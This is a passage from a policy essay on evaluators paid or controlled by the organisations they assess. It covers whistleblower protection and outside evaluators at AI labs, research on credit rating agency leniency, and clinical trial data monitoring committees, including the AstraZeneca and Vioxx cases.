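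SB 53 still leaves large gaps in protection. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many troubling findings fall well below that threshold. An engineer outside the safety team who notices a problem may not be protected by the law's special rules, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for people who report violations of law.

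SB 53 may not protect a researcher who reports that executives softened a risk finding. Suppose a safety team rates a danger as "moderate" and executives publish "low". Reporting the change could be protected, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. If the executives sincerely read ambiguous evidence differently, they probably broke no rule, and to be protected the researcher would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger itself was specific and catastrophic. Anthropic's August statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would have been a weak basis for such a complaint, although the private version was less confident.

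SB 53 protects a researcher who takes a serious concern to the attorney general, but not one who takes it to journalists or to an outside evaluator such as METR or Redwood. The EU directive allows people to go public in some cases, such as when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But it works through the national laws of EU countries, so an employee in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it.

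The federal bill would cover contractors and former employees across the United States, and would bar companies from using contracts to make workers waive its protections. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even this bill would not protect every honest disagreement about whether a model is safe enough.

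No such law fully prevents a company from using a pretext to punish staff who report bad news. Staff at AI companies handle confidential information all day, and many of them probably break some rule about it eventually. A company could overlook most of these breaches and discipline only the people it already distrusts. To show this, an employee would have to compare how the company treated similar breaches by others, and only the company has those records.

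### Outside evaluators need insiders who can talk

Outside evaluators depend on employees not only for access to systems but also to tell them which logs are complete, which tests nobody trusts any more, and what changed the week before an accident. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, so a good technical contact could save them much of their time. Korbak and colleagues wrote that close communication with outsiders had been essential to building trust during that investigation.

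Employees can also show an evaluator where they disagree with the company's official view. In METR's autumn interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI. If everyone had repeated their managers' estimate, METR might have mistaken caution for agreement and reported more confidence than the evidence justified.

The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their firings to end its work with METR or to narrow what outside evaluators could see. METR got its agreement in November, so the work did not end. Apollo Research soon complained that its embedded assessment was too narrow, but no public evidence connects those limits to the firings, and OpenAI may have planned them earlier.

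METR declined to comment on the dismissals when NPR asked, although Korbak had been its contact and believed he had lost his job over how he dealt with METR. It may not have known enough to comment, or may have had confidentiality duties. It also still needed OpenAI's permission for further work, and that kind of dependence makes it hard for an evaluator to defend the employees who help it.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Apollo's terms partly do this by including a list of pre-approved employees. The list protects the company's secrets and spares staff from guessing what is allowed, but it also prevents employees who are not on it from privately telling Apollo about something the listed staff missed.

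## What did credit rating learn about evaluators paid by those they rate?

For about fifty years, credit rating agencies have charged the companies they rate, and they have left researchers a far better record to study than AI evaluators have. They grade thousands of bonds on a common scale. Two agencies often grade the same bond, so researchers can compare their ratings and later check them against whether the borrower repaid. Economists have used this record to measure how ratings change with who pays the agency, how large the client is and how many rivals the agency has.

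### From subscribers to issuers

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to default on a debt, and how much investors would get back if it did. Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade from AAA down to D, and Moody's uses a similar scale. The most important boundary separates "investment grade" bonds, rated BBB− or higher, from speculative or "junk" bonds, rated BB+ or lower. Many pension funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, and the amount of capital insurers need depends on the ratings of what they own. A single step can therefore matter a good deal to a company that wants to borrow cheaply.

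Investors originally paid for ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. One explanation, mentioned in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying arrived at about the same time and let subscribers pass ratings on to people who had not paid. Once issuers paid, investors could read ratings for free. In 2008, S&P charged companies up to 0.0425% of the value of most bonds, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond.

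From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged issuers for bond ratings while S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher ratings until S&P also started charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so a stronger economy or looser standards across the industry would not explain why S&P caught up.

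The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this saved an issuer about a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives a more favourable account of the same episode. It found that after the switch, issuer-paid agencies improved relative to investor-paid ones in how accurately and promptly they predicted default. This is plausible because agencies consider a company's private information only when the company pays for the rating. S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned something reassuring. That would fit the increase among weaker borrowers, who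 have more to explain, but it fits the link with high fees less well, unless large issuers also shared more information. An agency that knows more about a client can also still rate it too generously.

### Adjustments beyond the model

Ratings failed worst in structured finance, where banks bundle loans or bonds into a pool and sell claims on it. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool divided into layers, or tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and the AAA tranche last. If a pool is worth $100 million and the agency's model allows a AAA tranche of $60 million, the pool can lose $40 million before AAA investors lose anything. If the agency approves $72 million instead, the pool can lose only $28 million before they do, and the bank has $12 million more in AAA notes, which are easy to sell.

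*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007, using one leading agency's model results and final ratings. It found that the agency routinely approved larger AAA tranches than its model allowed. In a 2009 version of the study, 84% of the agency's adjustments to its model enlarged the AAA tranche, and the average adjustment was 12.1% of the whole deal. For the deals with the least AAA under the model, the model allowed an average of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. The agency made almost no adjustment to the deals with the most AAA under the model.

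Neither the experience of a CDO's manager nor protections such as insurance explained the adjustments, though either could be a good reason for an analyst to overrule the model. Deals with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, so the analysts' judgement seems to have made the ratings less accurate. The agency also broke its own published limits on default risk. Only 1.4% of the AAA tranches in CDOs that closed before April 2007 met the limit for that grade. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its model and its limits, these tranches would have received BBB on average, and the CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less.

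The study had no data on fees, so it doesn't prove that the agency was trying to please issuers. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) provides stronger evidence of motive. It found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor had more lenient assumptions, and that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had just been shopping among honest opinions, the tranches with one rating should have defaulted more often, because the other agency might have refused them AAA. The opposite result suggests that agencies matched each other's leniency to keep the business.

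Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether bigger clients got better ratings. They studied 1,404 pairs of a deal and a rating agency between 1999 and 2011, most for European deals. For each pair, they added up the securities the issuer sold with that agency's rating in the surrounding twelve months. They converted the ratings of all the tranches in a deal into one number, the extra interest investors would normally demand for those grades.

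Efing and Hau compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same issuer, because large banks may put together safer deals than small ones, which would make comparing them misleading. Bank of America, for instance, gave S&P 76% more business than it gave Fitch. After controlling for late payments on the underlying loans and other signs of risk, they found that an agency with more of an issuer's business gave that issuer better ratings. They calculated that an increase of one standard deviation, or roughly four times as much business, was associated with a 41% improvement in ratings. On an average deal, that improvement is worth only 0.04 percentage points of interest, because most of the debt was already AAA.

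Issuers may also have moved their business to whichever agency had been most lenient, in which case leniency brought in the business rather than resulting from it. The data cannot fully separate the two explanations, but an agency that is lenient to win clients has much the same conflict of interest as one that is lenient to keep them. Agencies gave larger favours on complicated deals with many tranches and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, as the model by Bolton and colleagues had predicted for booms.

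S&P involved its commercial staff in such decisions. The US Justice Department's lawsuit quotes a July 2004 memorandum that gave S&P's "Client Value Managers", who handled relations with issuers, a part in discussing its rating criteria. A manager in that position could help a client by making the criteria easier to meet, without changing any individual rating directly.

A client's importance may affect ratings in other lines of business too. A study covered in Treasury & Risk's *Large banks win higher credit ratings* (2012) found that big banks systematically got better credit ratings for themselves than smaller banks did. But many investors expected governments to rescue the big banks, which would have been a legitimate reason for a better rating.

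### What a third agency changed

Policymakers often proposed more competition as a cure, and Fitch's growth made it possible to test that idea. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, growing faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn examined whether S&P's and Moody's ratings got better or worse where Fitch grew most.

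Ratings became worse on three measures as Fitch's share grew. When its share rose by one standard deviation, or 14 percentage points, the average company's rating rose by 0.19 steps, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step. A stricter comparison, which followed the same companies over time and controlled for their finances, reduced this to about one in nine and weakened the statistical evidence. Ratings also became less informative to investors about bond prices and worse at predicting default. Companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

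Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond publicly issued in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn suggest that a good reputation is worth less when rivals take part of the future income it would bring, so agencies put less effort into protecting it.

Fitch may still have grown in industries where something else was pushing ratings up. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the question with controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings. Results from other markets are also mixed. Another study found that insurance company ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market previously served only by A.M. Best. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which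 covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. The evidence gives little reason to expect competition to cure leniency, but it does not establish that competition generally causes it.

### Analysts with an eye on the next job

Credit analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated, usually for more money. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings these analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts became too generous to their future employers but did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general optimism is unlikely to explain the change. This is some of the clearest evidence that an analyst's career prospects,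 apart from the agency's income, can soften a finding.

Hopes of a better job can also make analysts work harder. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts and 24,406 of their ratings of structured products from 2000 to 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated. Kempf measured accuracy by how much a rating later needed correcting, a useful test because a separate team at Moody's made the corrections. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their colleagues were 78% more likely to get a job at such a bank.

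Better analysts might be both more accurate and more employable even if incentives had no effect. Kempf therefore looked at how the same analyst's accuracy changed when banks suddenly hired more people, or when colleagues who had started in the same year left for banks. A rise of one standard deviation in the chance of being hired improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

Kempf found favouritism in the same data. Rating a particular bank's deal generously raised an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, though being generous in general did not help analysts get hired. Banning all moves to banks would stop these favours, but it would also remove much of analysts' incentive to work hard. Kempf argues that a ban limited to companies the analyst has recently rated would do less damage.

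### Does reputation keep an agency honest?

The agencies have long answered critics by pointing to their reputation, since issuers would have no reason to buy ratings that investors didn't trust. In 1995, a former Moody's executive called the agency's track record its "bread and butter", and in June 2007, an equity analyst reported that S&P claimed "reputation is more important than revenues".

Some evidence supports the view that reputation restrains rating agencies. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison (2003), which covered 1997 to 2002 and found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn's explanation of Fitch's effect also assumes that reputation had done some good before competition weakened it. In Kempf's study, accurate analysts were rewarded for their accuracy, even if only by other employers.

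But reputation was not enough, since Efing and Hau found that the size of the client affected ratings. Agencies also had to weigh their reputation against fast-growing fees. Moody's annual revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, and S&P earned $561 million from structured finance in 2007 alone. Feedback on corporate bond ratings is also slow, since an agency may first rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures. The people who collect the fee may have retired before anyone learns whether the rating was right.

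Issuers also need ratings for reasons unrelated to trust. Enron and WorldCom kept their high ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. Regulators' and investment funds' rules still referred to ratings, so companies kept buying them. S&P, Moody's and Fitch had more than 90% of the market in 2008 and still dominate it.

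The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays arrangement with figures from the financial crisis. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could tell better deals from worse ones, but not that they were strict enough, because the same pattern would appear if an agency raised every rating by three steps. Griffin and Tang's complaint was about how high the ratings were, which investors who could hold only very safe bonds relied on.

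### What regulators tried after the crisis

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began tightening its rules for rating agencies in December 2008. One early rule barred anyone who helps determine a rating from negotiating the fee for it. Analysts can still know which clients matter, however, and an agency can still promote its more obliging analysts. Agencies have also broken such rules. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million to settle SEC charges that its commercial staff had pressed analysts in 2017 over a mortgage deal the agency hoped to win. S&P had itself reported the matter to the SEC, so separating analysts from commercial staff may at least have given its compliance staff a rule to enforce.

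The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, took effect in July 2010. It requires a rating agency to act when an analyst leaves for a company whose debt they helped rate. The agency must disclose the move, review the analyst's recent work and correct any rating that the conflict influenced. Researchers have used these disclosures to show that analysts favoured future employers. It is unclear whether the reviews have prevented any favours. Each agency reviews its own ratings after investors have relied on them, and has to admit to any problem it finds.

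Since 2010, another SEC rule has required a bank that gives one agency data for rating a structured deal to make the same data available to other registered agencies, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings. Hardly any have done so, because analysing a complicated deal is expensive, an unsolicited rating earns no fee, and an agency that embarrasses a bank may lose that bank's next deal. Access to the data alone was not enough to produce criticism, though rejected agencies have occasionally explained to investors why they would have been stricter.

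The SEC also inspects every registered agency each year. In 2012 the head of its Office of Credit Ratings said this oversight was "having a positive effect", according to an SEC announcement, but the SEC was judging its own work. Inspectors check whether agencies follow their procedures. US law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so inspectors can object that an analyst skipped a step but not that a bond's rating was wrong. The study of government debt is some independent evidence for oversight in general. It found that stronger regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings for market share.

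Since 2013, the European Union has required issuers of certain re-securitisations, which are bundles of already bundled debt, to change rating agency after four years. EU law also requires agencies to move individual analysts off a client after several years. The rule on changing agencies was too narrow to test rotation properly, because issuers created few re-securitisations after the financial crisis. Rotation is also difficult in a market with three large agencies, because a company that must leave one has only two others of similar standing and can still choose the more lenient.

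### Letting someone else pay or choose

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, sold its ratings to investors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. After coverage began, S&P's ratings responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so something else about those companies could have changed at the same time. Still, the result suggests that an agency takes more care when an independent rival may expose its mistakes.

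This seems at odds with what happened when Fitch grew. The difference may be that Fitch competed with S&P for the same issuers' fees, while Egan-Jones could not take any of those fees and could only make S&P look slow or lenient.

Replacing issuer-paid agencies with investor-paid ones is a different proposal, and the evidence for it is weaker. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) found that Rapid Ratings, which subscribers paid, was timelier and more accurate than Moody's. But *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is investor-paid, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

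Investors who pay for ratings also have a stake in the result. An investor who already owns a bond would rather not see it downgraded, while one betting against it would welcome a downgrade. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants who played the rater leaned towards their client's position. They leaned less when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice. In 2013 Egan-Jones settled SEC charges that included letting two analysts help rate companies whose securities they owned.

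Rating agencies also find it hard to make money when investors pay them. In the model in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019), investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but never take over the market, partly because other investors benefit from the ratings without paying. Photocopiers created the same problem in the 1970s by making it easy to share ratings with investors who hadn't paid for them.

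Senator Al Franken proposed that issuers keep paying for ratings but no longer choose the agency. A board with an investor majority would have assigned an agency to give each new structured product its first rating. Agencies could not have won this work by being lenient, and the board could have given more of it to those with better records. Random assignment was part of the package that worked on Gujarat's pollution auditors. But back-checks there took only weeks, while the board might have waited years to learn which agencies were accurate.

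Congress weakened the proposal before passing it. Dodd-Frank required the SEC to study an assignment system and gave it considerable freedom over what to do next. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report compared an assignment system with changes to the data-sharing rule and other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a roundtable. The SEC held the roundtable in 2013 but never created the board, so nobody knows whether assignment, the reform aimed most directly at the agencies' main conflict of interest, would have worked.

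### Penalties for one kind of mistake

Dodd-Frank also made it easier for investors to sue agencies and for the SEC to punish them. Supporters expected the threat to make ratings more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from 2006 to July 2010 with those from the following two years and found that ratings had become harsher but less useful.

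The odds that a bond got a junk rating rose by a factor of 1.19. If 30% of bonds had been junk before, about 34% would be afterwards. The odds of a false warning, which Dimitrov and colleagues define as a junk rating for a bond that did not default within a year, rose by a factor of 1.84. Investors also paid less attention to bad news from the agencies. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in share prices shrank from 2.5% to 1.2%. Upgrades moved bond prices as much as before.

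Dimitrov and colleagues attribute the changes to uneven legal risk. An agency may be sued if it gives a high rating to a company that then collapses, but nobody sues over a low rating for a company that survives. A cautious agency will therefore mark down some bonds it thinks are sound, and investors cannot tell whether a downgrade reflects new information or the agency's fear of being sued. This explanation fits the finding that the changes were greatest in industries where Fitch was weak and S&P and Moody's had the most future income to protect.

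The count of false warnings is a crude measure, because a junk rating does not predict that a company will fail within a year, and most companies with one survive any given year. The recovery from a deep recession could also have affected the results, but Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and found no similar change around the 2001 recession in the industries where the effect was strongest. The weaker reaction of bond and share prices is better evidence than the count of false warnings, because it does not depend on what a junk rating should mean. The study covered only corporate bonds, so lawsuits may have done more good in structured finance, where ratings had been much too generous.

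### What defaults reveal and AI tests do not

Economists could measure all this because borrowers default. One default proves little about a rating, since even a very safe borrower may fail, but a large number of them can show that an agency was too mild. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 unrelated bonds a grade that implies a 1% chance of default. About ten should fail, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 20. If 50 fail, the grade was too generous. (Real defaults cluster in recessions, so economists need data from several years before they can be so confident.)

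AI evaluators produce too few comparable findings for such a test. Suppose an evaluator judges five AI systems and gives each a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, when the true chance is 5%. There is a 77% chance that none of them will have an accident, in which case the evaluator's record will look perfect. If the company replaces all five systems within a year, nobody will find out that the estimates were too low. When an accident happens, it may involve a weakness that the evaluator was not allowed to examine.

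Credit researchers could also compare two agencies' ratings of the same bond. Jiang and colleagues could detect a change of a fifth of a rating category only because Moody's had rated the same bonds under an arrangement that stayed the same. Two AI evaluators seldom assess the same system with the same access, and they have no common scale for measuring how much milder one is than the other.

An agency can rate a company's bonds from its public accounts even if the company refuses to pay. Unreleased AI models are more like collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), whose issuers could prevent a rating by withholding data. CDO ratings also relied heavily on judgement, and a few large clients paid for many of the ratings. Even with CDOs, though, defaults on the underlying loans eventually became public, and Griffin and Tang could check the agency's adjustments against the downgrades of 2008 and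 2009.

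## How do clinical trials protect their monitors from the sponsor?

The sponsor of a clinical trial is whoever pays for and organises it, usually a company. Evidence that a drug is killing people can build up within months, while the company that hopes to sell the drug is still paying for the trial. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), so that the sponsor does not have to judge that evidence alone. Its members are outside experts who review the results as they accumulate and can advise the sponsor to stop the trial.

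### Why somebody has to look early

Suppose 8,000 people with diabetes join a trial, and half get a new drug while the rest get an older treatment. People with diabetes often have heart attacks anyway, so a doctor whose patient has one cannot tell whether the drug caused it. If 40 people on the drug and 20 on the older treatment have had heart attacks after six months, there is good reason to suspect the drug, but only someone who can compare the two groups will notice. Doctors and patients usually do not know who is getting which treatment, because knowing could change how they behave.

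The sponsor could make the comparison, but it has a lot of money at stake in the result. Seeing the results would also make it harder for the sponsor to change how the trial measures success. Another study might show halfway through that a different measure is better, but if the sponsor had already seen its own results, nobody could rule out that it switched because its drug was ahead on the new measure.

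Some clinical trials, mostly government ones, had data monitoring committees by the early 1960s. In 1967 an advisory group proposed making them formal, and drug companies began to use them more widely in the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, describes how they should work in *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006). The FDA published a draft revision, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, in February 2024 but still listed it as a draft in July 2026, so the 2006 guidance remains current. Neither document is binding. The law requires a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot give consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm.

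### From appointment to advice

The sponsor, or a steering committee it has set up, generally appoints the members of the monitoring committee. There can be as few as three. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician.

The FDA advises sponsors to keep people with serious conflicts of interest off monitoring committees. Members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor apart from their pay for serving on the committee, and doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve. The 2024 draft extends the financial rule to the sponsor's direct competitors. A similar rule for AI evaluators would have barred Goodfire from assessing OpenAI while Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, held shares in Goodfire. The FDA also warns against "intellectual" conflicts, meaning strong views about the treatment that could prevent a member from judging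 the data fairly. Many AI evaluators chose their work because they hold strong views about the danger of AI, so a strict version of this rule would exclude many of them.

Before anyone sees results, the committee and the sponsor agree on a charter. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, who may attend, what data members will see and what they can recommend. Either side may write the first draft.

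A statistician prepares the interim reports. The FDA prefers someone who has no part in running the trial, since a statistician who knows the interim results and sits in on the sponsor's planning could reveal those results by a facial expression. The sponsor can read the open part of each report, which covers matters such as how many people have enrolled and dropped out but doesn't compare the treatments. Only the committee and the statistician see the closed part, which compares the groups. Meetings are divided the same way, so the sponsor's staff can answer questions in the open session but must leave before the closed one.

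The committee also needs a rule for when good results justify stopping the trial, because checking the data repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. Researchers often treat a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). If a drug does nothing and the committee applies that test at five evenly spaced checks, it has about a 14% chance of finding a "benefit" at one or more of them. The widely used O'Brien–Fleming boundary lowers that chance to 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at the early checks.

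| Look | Share of the data available | p-value needed to stop for benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.041 |

The FDA expects committees to treat such boundaries as guidelines, not binding rules. A committee might let a trial continue after the drug has passed the boundary for benefit if a worrying side effect is emerging. Committees usually need less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. They can also stop a trial for futility, when the drug is unlikely to succeed even if the trial runs to the end.

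The committee usually advises the sponsor to continue the trial. It can also recommend lowering the dose, excluding people at special risk, having the sponsor warn participants about a newly discovered danger, or pausing or ending the trial. If all is well, its report may be one sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. The committee deliberately leaves out details that might reveal to the sponsor how the drug is doing. It keeps separate minutes of its closed sessions, which the FDA can request after the trial ends.

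### A vaccine announcement that the committee disputed

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in its American trial. According to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*, the figure came from an interim analysis of 32,449 participants, 141 of whom fell ill. By that night, the trial's monitoring committee had told the company and two government bodies that it was concerned. Within hours, one of those bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), issued a public statement. It warned that AstraZeneca might have given an "incomplete view of the efficacy data" by using outdated information (Gale, 2021).

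The committee had also written to the company, and the press soon obtained the letter. The committee put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). In ContagionLive's summary, the committee accused the company of deliberately misleading the public. The passages quoted in newspapers were a little milder. In them, the committee called the data outdated and potentially misleading, and objected that AstraZeneca had released the most favourable figures instead of the most recent and complete ones.

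CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data* reported that AstraZeneca said its analysis covered cases up to 17 February, the cut-off for a pre-planned interim analysis, and agreed to give the committee its latest data. The defence was reasonable, because keeping to a planned analysis normally prevents a company from choosing a flattering cut-off after seeing the results. But newer results existed by late March, and the announcement did not indicate to the public that they were less favourable.

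Three days after the first announcement, AstraZeneca published a new efficacy figure of 76%, based on 190 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 82%. Most of those cases were already included in the earlier figure of 79%, so the added cases must have shown much lower efficacy to bring it down by three points. The trial gave the vaccine to two people for every one who got a placebo, so the first figure implies about 42 cases among vaccinated people and 99 in the placebo group, and the second about 62 and 128. About 20 of the 49 added cases were therefore in vaccinated people and 29 in the placebo group, an efficacy of only about 65%. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on so few cases, but it explains why the committee wanted them included. The final published result was 74%.

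The committee had advantages that most evaluators lack. It already had the newer data, so it did not need AstraZeneca's cooperation to know that 79% was too high. The company had announced a single number, which the committee could compare with its own. NIAID, not AstraZeneca, had organised the committee, which oversaw several vaccine trials that the US government supported. Its members had little to lose by annoying one manufacturer and could complain to a public body.

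### Heart attacks in the VIGOR trial

Twenty years earlier, a committee with closer ties to the sponsor had faced a more dangerous problem in the VIGOR trial of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck began selling as Vioxx in 1999. Older painkillers could cause fatal stomach bleeding, and Merck hoped to show that its drug was safer. In the trial, 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or an older drug, naproxen. Those on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach problems but more heart attacks.

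The monitoring committee saw the difference while the trial was still running. In November 1999 it learned that 79 people on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, against 41 on naproxen, NPR reported in 2006 from documents that had come out in lawsuits. According to the committee's minutes, the trends were "disconcerting" but the number of events was small. The committee voted to continue the trial and meet again in a month. In December the risk was still about twice as high on rofecoxib, and the committee again voted to continue. Merck was to prepare a plan for analysing the heart results.

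If the two drugs had been equally safe, a split as uneven as 79 to 41 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. Committees look at many side effects on several occasions, so they should expect some uneven splits, but hardly one like this. However, naproxen might have been protecting people's hearts, and because nobody in the trial took a placebo, the committee could not tell whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. This made little difference to the people in the trial, since they were at greater risk on rofecoxib either way. Letting the trial finish gave doctors firmer evidence about both stomachs and hearts, but it also left thousands of people on the drug that was doing worse.

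NPR also reported that the committee's chair and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck shares. Shortly before the trial ended, while his committee was still responsible for it, he agreed to consult for Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day. Under the FDA's later guidance, either tie would have been a reason to keep him off the committee. No public evidence shows that these ties influenced his judgement, and the whole committee made the decisions to continue the trial.

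The trial's results were published in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, criticizes how the article presented the risks. It gave the risk of stomach problems on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, as is usual, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, reporting a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen. A hurried reader would see a benefit of naproxen, although the same result means that heart attacks were four to five times as common on rofecoxib. The article suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts. An FDA reviewer later pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported this.

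The article also left out three heart attacks, all in people taking rofecoxib. It stopped counting heart problems on 10 February 2000 but counted stomach problems for another month, and the three fell in between. With them, the total on rofecoxib rises from 17 to 20, against four on naproxen. The published rates were 0.4% and 0.1%, whereas the FDA received the figures 0.5% and 0.1%, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

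Accounts differ about who chose the earlier date. Thomas Schnitzer, who co-wrote the article, told Pharm Exec that the committee had set it. The journal's editors wrote in 2006 that Merck had chosen it shortly before the trial ended. If Schnitzer is right, the committee that was supposed to watch for harm helped make the published harm look smaller, perhaps without intending to.

In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (2006), Merck representative Michael Heinley called any suggestion that the company had acted improperly "simply false" and wrote that its marketing had given balanced information about risks. A law firm hired by Merck's board also found that managers had behaved responsibly. Another lawyer told the Los Angeles Times, in *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, that this finding could not surprise anyone because such firms are "not paid to be impartial".

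### Three trials that ended differently

Merck kept selling rofecoxib until September 2004, when a monitoring committee advised it to stop another trial, which was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Merck then withdrew the drug from the market (Nissen, 2006, *ADAPT*). In the final count, 46 people on rofecoxib had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on a placebo. The gap was smaller than the one the VIGOR committee had seen, but because the comparison was with a placebo, nobody could attribute it to a protective effect of the other drug. The people in the colon trial also had less to gain from continuing than patients in pain.

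A third rofecoxib trial, in older people with memory problems, had no monitoring committee. Merck told the FDA in July 2001 that 29 of 1,067 people on the drug had died, against 17 of 1,075 on a placebo, according to Medical Xpress (2008), which reported on a study of documents from lawsuits. That count apparently left out people who died more than 14 days after they stopped taking the pills. Merck's own analysis three months earlier had included those deaths, covered a second trial as well, and shown a far wider gap. A committee with access to the unblinded data could have asked for an analysis that followed everyone, including people who stopped taking the pills. The VIGOR example suggests it might also have done nothing, but without a committee, nobody outside Merck was in a position to ask.

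Ignoring the planned procedure can also do damage when it stops a trial early. The ADAPT trial was testing whether naproxen or celecoxib, a drug similar to rofecoxib, could prevent Alzheimer's disease. In December 2004 its leaders stopped treatment after alarming news about celecoxib from a different trial, not because ADAPT's own results had crossed an agreed limit. Nissen argues that this left data nobody could reliably interpret. Stopping may have spared patients a risk, but doctors lost most of what the trial could have taught them about the size of that risk.

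Estimates of the harm rofecoxib caused vary widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* puts it at about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States and 10,000 deaths. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of up to 120,000 heart problems, of which 40,000 to 60,000 were fatal.

### Who controls the paper

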